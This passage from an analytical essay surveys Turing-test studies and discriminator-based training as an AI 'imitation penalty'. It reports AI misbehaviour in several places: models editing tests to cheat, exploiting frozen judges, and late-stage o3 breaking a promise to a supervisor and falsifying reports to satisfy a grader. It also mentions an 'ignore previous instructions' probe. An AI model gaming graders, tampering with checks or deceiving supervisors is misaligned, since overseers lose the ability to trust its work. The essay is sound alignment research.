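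Collecting more texts may not help a detector if the AI keeps adapting, because the older texts come from a different distribution. Suppose the AI changes after every 100 texts. At a distance of 0.1 from human text, a detector that counts a telltale phrase in 100 texts has an AUROC of about 0.92. If adaptation reduces the distance to 0.02, the AUROC falls to about 0.61. Combining texts from several versions helps only if those versions differ from human text in the same way.

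Trainers have an advantage over outsiders because they can pause the imitator and generate as many texts as they like, so Chakraborty and colleagues' argument holds within each round of training. But if the penalty works, the distance shrinks from round to round, and the necessary batch grows to about 27,000 texts at a distance of 0.01 and 2.7 million at 0.001. Sadasivan and colleagues' single-text bound therefore better describes the later rounds of successful adaptation, when each verdict is close to chance.

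That outcome would be a failure for a teacher trying to catch cheating, but it is the goal of the imitation penalty, provided that the total variation distance is actually small. The trainers can check part of this by training a new detector on the imitator's latest outputs. If the new detector can distinguish them from human text, the old one had merely stopped working. If it can't, the imitator may be close to human, or the difference may be one that kind of detector can't learn.

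## What Turing tests show about human discriminators

Trainers could also use people as the discriminator, as Turing did in his original game. People cost more than software, but they can ask questions, follow up on odd replies and notice things that developers built no detector for. In the three-party form of the test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. The machine's win rate *w* is the fraction of games in which the judge picks the machine as the person. The judge therefore labels the machine "machine" in 1 − *w* of the games and the person "machine" in *w* of them, so the distinguishing advantage is (1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*, which is zero at a win rate of 50%.

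### A prompt that changed the verdict

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, an online recruitment site. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes. A typical conversation had eight messages. Each participant judged four games and served as the human witness in four others.

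The AI witnesses were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The basic prompt told the language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also included recent news and details of the study. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these two models because they did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the judge judged the AI to be the human.

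| AI witness | Students as judges | Online workers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA was there to check that the judges were not guessing. If they had been, it would have won about half its games, but it won only 23% overall.

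The persona raised GPT-4.5's overall win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%, with no change to either model's weights. The judges' advantage against GPT-4.5 fell from 0.28 to below zero. At λ = 10, that would remove a penalty of 2.8 points, almost three times the range of the task reward in the earlier examples. So the judges were mostly testing how the model presented itself. The persona may have changed other behaviour too, but the experiment did not measure that.

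Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This is a fair defense of the claim that these systems pass, but it also points to a problem for an imitation penalty, since training could find the same easy solution.

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is also too high for an accurate imitation, because an exact imitator of the participants would win half its games. Judges who are wrong 73% of the time have an advantage of −0.46, and reversing their verdicts would give an advantage of 0.46. The class distance takes this reversed test into account if T contains it. But a trainer who only subtracts reward when a judge picks out the AI would push the AI past human behaviour, towards whatever judges expect of humans. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures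 how well a system fits a judge's idea of people. They add that some real people would also win more than half their games against others, so GPT-4.5 might resemble one unusually convincing person.

The judges' questions help explain why presentation counted for so much. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style or the flow of the conversation. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. One of the more accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness lacked knowledge an AI should have, so even a penalty based on good judging would partly train the AI to feign ignorance.

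### Stricter rules and another language

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that no earlier experiment followed Turing's instructions. In their own experiment, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they set no time limit, put the judge and the witnesses in separate rooms, and let each participant play only once. They also ran the game Turing described first, in which a man pretends to be a woman, because Turing had asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine in the man's place. Judges were right in only 16 of the 37 games with a man and a woman, but they identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of its 37 games, so the model failed badly by Turing's standard.

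Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit but got a very different result. They expected a test in Finnish to expose the model, since models train on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each of 36 participants sent written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw the two answers together. The researchers had the model write the prompt for its own role, and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. In the final verdicts, 17 participants were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

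Colloquial Finnish misled the judges, who cited it as a sign of a human author in 23 assessments, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. They did better when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings, or probed for known weaknesses of language models, but half of the judges began with language.

| Experiment | AI witness | Judges | Length of game | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
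| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | Students and online workers | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, repeat | GPT-5 with persona | Online workers | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, told to write formally | University students and staff | No limit; average 14 minutes | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, prompt written by the model | Volunteers in Finland | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |

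Temtsin and colleagues suspect that models passed earlier Turing tests because the time limits were short. Extra time probably helps judges a little. Jones and Bergen tested ELIZA and LLaMa with the persona in shorter and longer games, and online workers were about ten percentage points more accurate against each in the longer ones, though either difference alone could be due to chance. Even in the longer games, they identified LLaMa only 44% of the time. In Temtsin and colleagues' own data, game length did not reliably predict whether the judge was right, and the Finnish judges took far longer and did no better than chance.

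The model and its prompt probably explain more of the gap. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that passed. Its prompt specified formal language with frequent grammatical errors, in at most two sentences, which is an unusual style for a student making conversation. The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, which a model cannot follow by writing text. Unless the software added a delay, quick replies may have revealed that it was a machine. GPT-4o, without a persona, lost nearly four games in five under Jones and Bergen's looser rules.

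The judges' background also matters. The San Diego students were more accurate than the online workers against all six AI witnesses, perhaps because the human witnesses were fellow students who shared their slang and knowledge of the campus. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect better in *Individual Turing Test*. They used several methods to make a small model imitate a volunteer, drawing on ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Five strangers who had read a short profile picked some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies most often.

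Even friends can fail to tell a person from an AI imitation if the rules discourage them from using what they know about that person. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), 20 friends and colleagues of one of the paper's authors chatted with both the author and an AI imitation. They correctly chose the author in 13 rounds, which is consistent with chance. The game used set topics, such as saving a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to discourage questions about shared memories, which would have immediately revealed who the author was.

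Most of these samples are too small to support a safety case. If the Finnish judges were right in 17 of the 33 games they decided, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 68%. Trainers would need about 2,400 games to measure an advantage to within 0.04, the class distance in the earlier examples.

### Asking questions and reading transcripts

Having people read the AI's recorded conversations would take less work than having them hold new ones. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy this loses. The study used 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment in which each judge had talked to a single witness, either a person or an AI. The original judges had been right 64.8% of the time. The 109 students who read the transcripts, 50 each, were right only 48.6% of the time.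 They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of cases, but real people in only 58%. Two language models judging the same transcripts were less accurate than the students. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time.

The readers saw every question and answer, so their main disadvantages were that they couldn't choose the next question or see the timing of the replies. The comparison is imperfect because the original judges were recruited through social media, while the readers were students. But the readers recognised real people and ELIZA about as well as the original judges did, and did worse only on the GPT witnesses. A general difference in ability or effort would probably have affected the results for all types of witness.

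Readers were also less accurate on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the original judges ended a conversation early once the witness was clearly an AI, so the short transcripts contained the best clues. If so, one well-chosen question helps a discriminator more than extra text does.

### Practised readers

Skill can make up for the lack of interaction, at least with longer texts. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine people to judge articles of up to a thousand words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the rest to the same headlines. Four of the readers rarely used language models or never used them for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, an advantage of about 0.05, though they were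 confident in their answers. The five who often wrote or edited with language models flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, an advantage of 0.89. None of them had training or feedback.

The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on 1 of 300 articles. For the hardest batch, Russell and colleagues collected the experts' clues in a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who used the guidebook. The majority vote still caught all 30, but one expert caught none of them. That expert mistook contractions and slang for signs of a human writer, much as the Finnish judges did.

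Jones and Bergen found no comparable benefit from experience. Neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models predicted which judges would be right. The two findings are compatible because the experts had spent their time editing AI prose and were reading whole articles of the kind they edited. A five-minute chat gives the judge only a few short lines from a model playing a role.

Expert panels would be expensive to train against. At $2 per article for each of five readers, judging a million articles would cost $10 million, compared with about $376,000 for a commercial detector. People also get tired. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of 1,054 readers of human and AI-written news, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30. A training run that needs millions of verdicts would therefore need a very large pool of readers, few of whom would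 be experts. The study found no reliable ability among its readers to tell human and AI-written news apart.

### Differences that people overlook

A judge may fail because the text contains no sign of its source or because the judge missed the signs. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) worked out how much each cause contributed. In their experiments, 3,824 people each read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. The researchers measured sensitivity, which is zero for someone who is guessing. When participants were asked to pick the AI's answer, sensitivity was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When they were asked to pick the human's answer, which is the same choice, it was 1.10 and 0.27.

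The text still contained plenty of evidence about which answers came from GPT-5. A simple statistical model that used 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5, acting as the judge, reached a sensitivity of about 2. Many people still treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but no longer did. People who often used chatbots had partly adjusted. These results suggest that many people adapt slowly to a changing imitator when they get no feedback.

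Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) consider human judgement too low a bar, so they replace it with a neural classifier in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models, most of them small, imitate X, Bluesky and Reddit users' replies to real posts. When the prompt described the user, the classifier distinguished the models' replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy. The description made hardly any difference, unlike the persona that convinced Jones and Bergen's judges. Ten examples of the user's own replies helped the models more, as did relevant earlier posts. When the researchers also chose the most human-looking of 20 drafts, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, which is still an advantage of 0.4 to 0.6.

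The draft that looked most human was also the closest in meaning to what the user wrote only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance alone would give 5%. On Bluesky, drafts chosen for meaning typically scored 0.51 for similarity in meaning to the real reply, compared with 0.32 for drafts chosen to look human. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the selection for meaning used the real reply. But even without any selection, the prompts that best reduced detection also lowered the similarity. Pressure to avoid detection changed how the models wrote but did not bring their meaning closer to what people had written.

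Toxicity was one of the features that most consistently distinguished the AI replies from the human ones. To remove that difference, an imitator would have to be as toxic as the users it copies.

### What a human-judged penalty would have caught

Human judges would have penalised ELIZA, GPT-4-Turbo and, to a lesser extent, the newer models without a persona. A panel of practised readers would have penalised nearly every AI-written article. Judges might also have discouraged one unsafe behaviour. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. People do not usually obey such a command from a stranger, and an AI that does is easy to hijack. Few judges gave the command, but if any models gave themselves away by obeying it, a penalty would have made them safer.

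The same judges would have penalised honesty, since in 19% of games they asked outright whether the witness was human.

The judges would almost certainly have missed rare harms. GPT-4.5 with the persona played 254 games and gave about four replies in each, or roughly 1,000 replies. If one reply in 10,000 were harmful, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing one in those games, and small talk makes that chance even smaller. The judges in these experiments read chats, articles, social-media replies and answers about stories, but they did not see an AI run code or manage money, so their verdicts would have done little to restrain an AI doing those tasks.

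Trainers could tell judges to ask for dangerous help instead of making small talk, but the judges' expectations would then matter even more. Some of the online workers asked witnesses to say something taboo, and a judge who thinks only a person would say it will count a refusal as evidence of a machine.

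## What happens when a model is trained against the discriminator

Most of the detectors and judges described so far assessed AIs that nobody had trained to fool them. An imitation penalty does train the AI to fool its discriminator, and the result depends heavily on whether the discriminator is fixed or adaptive.

In the first section's table of answers, people are confident and correct 50% of the time, say "I don't know" 40% of the time, and are confident and wrong 10% of the time. The ideal discriminator for the AI's starting mix gives these three kinds of answer a 0.625, 0.5 and 0.25 probability of being human, respectively. If the trainers freeze that discriminator and reward the AI with its score, the AI's best policy is to be confident and correct every time, if it can. It would then score 0.625 on average, higher than the 0.54 or so that real people score, even though its total variation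 distance from them would have risen from 0.2 to 0.5.

The exaggerated trait happens to be a good one here. But if a fixed discriminator treated typing errors as a sign of a human author, the output it scored highest would be full of typing errors.

An adaptive discriminator corrects the exaggeration. After retraining on the AI's new answers, it would assign a confident, correct answer only a one-in-three probability of being human, so the AI would gain by saying "I don't know" more often. If the AI then said only "I don't know", the next discriminator would reject that answer, and the cycle could repeat. Trainers therefore usually update both the AI and the discriminator in small steps.

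### Freezing and retraining the same discriminator

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen discriminator with a continually retrained one in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that compared the two models' answers to the same prompts. In one version, they trained the discriminator on the small model's outputs, froze it, and used its scores as the reward. After about 300 steps, the small model was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers to the test prompts average 329. When they kept retraining the discriminator, the small model's training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

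Even then, the imitation was visibly imperfect. Training increased the average length of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 345 tokens to 414, moving it away from GPT-5-Chat's. Ye and colleagues chose which version of each model to report partly based on whether its answers were an acceptable length, so other versions may have drifted further.

Video generators show a similar contrast. In *CoRe* (2026), the gap between the reward scores of generated and real videos grew during training when the reward model was fixed, but stayed near zero when it was repeatedly updated. Because a reward model that discriminates poorly can give equal scores to videos of unequal quality, the method also pulls the internal features of generated videos towards those of real ones. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that an evaluator and a model that adapt to each other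 can settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### When the discriminator is too good

Adaptive training can also fail because the discriminator tells real outputs from generated ones too easily. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explained why this stalled the image generators of the time. Real and generated images each occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the two parts hardly ever coincide. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists, which gives 1 to real images and their close neighbours, and 0 to generated images and theirs. A GAN's generator learns from how a slight change to an image would change the score, but for almost all of these images a slight change has no effect.

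The same holds approximately for a nearly perfect discriminator. If its scores and their slopes are within ε of the perfect one's, the gradient that reaches the generator is smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how sharply the generator's outputs respond to its weights. At ε = 0.01 the gradient is at most about 1% of M, and at ε = 0.0001 it is at most about 0.01%.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in under 50 steps, even when the generator's images looked very good. Over 4,000 steps of discriminator training, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed maximising log D as a remedy, but this made the gradients larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and following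 them made the images worse. Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding random noise to both real and generated images so that the two distributions overlap.

Language models need a different method, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Trainers usually sample several answers to a prompt, score each one, and make the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the discriminator scores every answer close to zero, the scores differ too little to give much of a training signal. Some methods divide the scores by their spread across the sampled answers, which can turn the difference between 0.0001 and 0.0002 into a strong signal, but a difference that small may be noise.

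Christiano writes in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the evaluator and the imitator need "rough parity", and Ye and colleagues' results fit this. They had GPT-4o rate answer quality, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion one lowered a 3-billion imitator's score from 48.9 to 47.8. A discriminator can also be too weak. Skipping its initial training lowered a 7-billion imitator's score from 50.8 to 49.0, about the same as simple fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers (49.2).

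Some training methods keep the model and discriminator matched by limiting when the discriminator is updated. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody. When rewarded only for harmony, the model repeated the same few simple chords. They added a reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the chords came from real music. After a warm-up period, they updated the discriminator only when this reward had recently averaged more than 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) updated their discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs fell below 80%.

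The transfer argument holds only if the discriminator is close to the best test in T, so holding the discriminator back conflicts with it. If half the outputs come from each source, 80% accuracy is an advantage of 0.6, and a discriminator that trainers stop improving at that level may be far from the best available. Trainers could use one discriminator for training and a second, unrestricted one to measure the distance afterwards. Arjovsky and Bottou in effect made such a measurement, and found a distance close to the maximum of 1 for images that looked good.

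### Combining the discriminator with a task reward

Damani and colleagues' method closely resembles the imitation penalty because it also includes a task reward. This reward is 1 if an answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise, and they multiply it by the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the reference set.

In one experiment, a small model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return two files, its solution and the test that checks it. It could cheat by editing the test. The reference answers came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. When the only reward was passing the test, the model cheated more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator, it cheated about 1% of the time, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

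Cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model. An exact imitator of the reference would have cheated 10% of the time. The model cheated less than that, and the experiment does not establish why.

A KL penalty did not prevent the cheating, but its weight was at most 0.01, which is almost no restriction. Under the formula in the section on rare harms, a weight of 0.01 lets an output become up to e^100 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

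Multiplying the two rewards worked much better on the puzzles than adding them with equal weight. Suppose the discriminator gives 0 to every cheating answer and 0.5 to every honest one, and the model can solve 20% of the puzzles honestly. If the trainers add the rewards, honest answers average 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and cheating answers get 1. If they multiply them, honest answers average 0.1 and cheating answers get 0. The imitation penalty is additive, so it keeps cheating from getting the higher reward only if λ is large enough. In this example, honest answers get the higher average reward once the discriminator's score has a weight above 1.6.

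Multiplication also treats rare harms differently. If people commit the harmful act once in a million outputs and the AI commits it once in ten thousand, an ideal discriminator gives an output containing it about a 1% probability of being human. The output then keeps only about a fiftieth of the reward it would earn at D = 0.5. This loss does not shrink when the act is rare, whereas the class distance does. However, the discriminator has to learn to recognise the act from one AI output in ten thousand. The output also cannot lose more than its own reward, which would not deter an AI that tampers with a whole day's ratings.

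When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. They then gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. Training became more stable and the stories scored better, but the discriminator could no longer test anything the descriptions left out.

### A Turing test as the reward

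Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to imitate particular people, using a method they call Turing-RL. The imitator, Qwen3-8B, receives some of a person's earlier messages, a summary of their personality and the current conversation, and writes their next message. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, acts as a fixed discriminator. It compares the imitation with the person's real message and gives a score *s* from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the real message is more likely to be the human one and 7 means that the imitation is. The reward is

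r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 1 gives a reward of 0, a score of 4 (an even match) gives 0.5, and any score of 5 or more gives about 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the score at 5 because the model had exploited the judge in preliminary experiments. They reasoned that an imitation that seems much more human than a real person's message is probably a sign of reward hacking. The cap limits this exaggeration but leaves some incentive for it, because a 5 still gives a higher reward than a 4.

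A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the results, so tricks that worked only on the training judge would not count as progress. Wang and colleagues also showed the real and imitated messages to 360 online workers and asked which the real person wrote. The table gives the share of choices that went to the imitation, with 600 choices per cell.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real messages | 0.49 | 0.41 |
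| Fine-tuning, then a reward for matching the real message's content | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing-RL | 0.57 | 0.50 |

An exact imitator would score 0.50. On Reddit, Turing-RL raised the model to that level, though the content reward did about as well. On chat, fine-tuning had already reached 0.49, and Turing-RL pushed the score above 0.50, which by this one test made the model more convincing but a worse imitation. A discriminator that reversed the workers' verdicts on chat would have an advantage of 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the judges before this training.

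Some difference may have remained on Reddit even though the workers' results there were near chance. For 50 people from each source, Wang and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.6's verdicts with the majority vote of about six workers. Sonnet was generally more accurate, and the workers matched it only on the Turing-RL chat messages. Both were worst at telling the Turing-RL messages from real ones.

The training changed content as well as style. Sonnet rated messages from Turing-RL about as close in content to what the person had written as those from the model rewarded for matching content. Pagan and colleagues had found that choosing the most human-looking drafts did little to bring their meaning closer to the real reply, but their classifier, unlike the judge in Turing-RL, did not compare each draft with that reply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imitator may learn to exploit a judge's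 blind spots, and that a model trained to pass for a specific person would be well suited to impersonation and fraud.

### Learning to be mistaken for a stronger model

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tests whether a model trained only to fool a discriminator also becomes better at the task. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained to imitate the stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also served as the discriminator. DeepSeek received each question with the small model's answer and had to judge whether it had written that answer itself. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that DeepSeek gave to "yes". The training used neither answers written by DeepSeek nor the correct answers.

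Separate runs covered four kinds of task, with 1,000 training questions for each. The first column of numbers is DeepSeek's average distinguishing advantage before training. Accuracy is measured on new questions and averaged over three runs.

| Task | DeepSeek's advantage | Accuracy before | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 0.19 | 57.9% | 12.4 |
| School mathematics | 0.11 | 55.7% | 13.0 |
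| Programming | 0.28 | 38.8% | 5.4 |
| Database queries | 0.33 | 47.9% | 11.9 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve runs. The largest gain came in mathematics, where DeepSeek was worst at telling its own answers from the small model's. A discriminator with a small advantage can still provide a useful signal if it detects the differences that matter.

Two controls tested whether DeepSeek was responding to correctness or to formatting. For each task, the experimenters took 100 correct answers from the small model and made two small edits, separately and together. One edit made the answer wrong, for instance by replacing the final number or reversing the sort order in a database query. The other added a harmless line at the start. The error typically cut DeepSeek's probability of claiming the answer by a factor of about 3.5 for common-sense questions, 12 for mathematics, 17 for programming and 72 for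 database queries. The extra line changed it by a factor of about two in every task.

These controls are good evidence that correctness mattered, but they have two weaknesses. In the common-sense and mathematics tasks, the edit left the explanation unchanged, so DeepSeek may have been rejecting answers because they contradicted the explanation. Adding one line is also a narrow test of style, since AI-text detectors respond strongly to the writing habits of AI assistants.

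DeepSeek's scores also gave partial credit. When all four of the small model's attempts at a programming problem were wrong, the attempt that passed more of the individual checks received the higher reward in about 62% of comparisons. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Depending on the task, 74% to 93% of groups had tied scores under the correctness reward, compared with at most 1.1% under DeepSeek's. That may be why DeepSeek's verdicts produced slightly higher accuracy than the correctness reward on common-sense questions and database queries.

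Another set of runs used GPT-5 Mini as the discriminator. Measured accuracy rose by 13.3, 6.9 and 15.6 points on three tasks but fell by 22.7 points in mathematics, even though the small model fooled GPT-5 Mini more often there. GPT-5 Mini had accepted 85% of the mathematics answers from the start, so the small model had little to gain from better ones. The small model also increasingly wrote its final answers in a notation that the scoring program rejected, so its mathematics may not have become worse. Each task had only one run with this discriminator.

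The DeepSeek runs support an important part of the safety case for imitation, since training against the discriminator made the small model more accurate even though nobody had specified accuracy as a goal. But DeepSeek's accuracy was 26 to 41 percentage points higher than the small model's, so answering correctly made the small model look more like DeepSeek. If an imitator were already more accurate than the people it copied, the same reward would push its accuracy down. The experiments did not measure harm, and a discriminator that detects a wrong number might miss dangerous advice. Trainers could adapt the editing control to check this, for example by changing "never mix these" to "always mix these" in human answers and recording how far the score falls.

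### Learning to please the grader

An imitator might pass for human because it has learned to act as people do, or because it has learned to work out what the discriminator accepts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the general form of this problem in reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores a model's outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so training cannot favour the second.

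To test whether a model follows its grader or its developers, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that cares only about what its developers want should follow the leaders in both cases. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in a prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

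They applied this method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one exercise, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
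|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second exercise, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and EU law. Their behaviour changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other, which makes it less likely that the later versions had just absorbed the documents better. However, the trend was unclear in some of the coding tests.

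Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preferences. In the original version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, switching the supposed preference shifted the rate of a harmless coding habit by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

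None of these graders tested for human likeness, so the results do not show that an imitation penalty would have the same effect. There is some reason to expect it, because a model that can predict the discriminator's scores will do at least as well as one that copies people. Retraining the discriminator may not help, because it removes particular tricks once they become common but leaves in place the strategy of producing whatever the current discriminator accepts. The difference between that strategy and copying people would matter most after training, when the discriminator no longer scores the model's output.

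A discriminator with access to the imitator's internals might detect more. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Trainers could also apply the two-copy method to an imitator. They would teach one copy that the discriminator classifies refusals of dangerous requests as human, and the other that it classifies them as machine-written. If the second copy refused much less often, its good behaviour in training would have depended on the discriminator.
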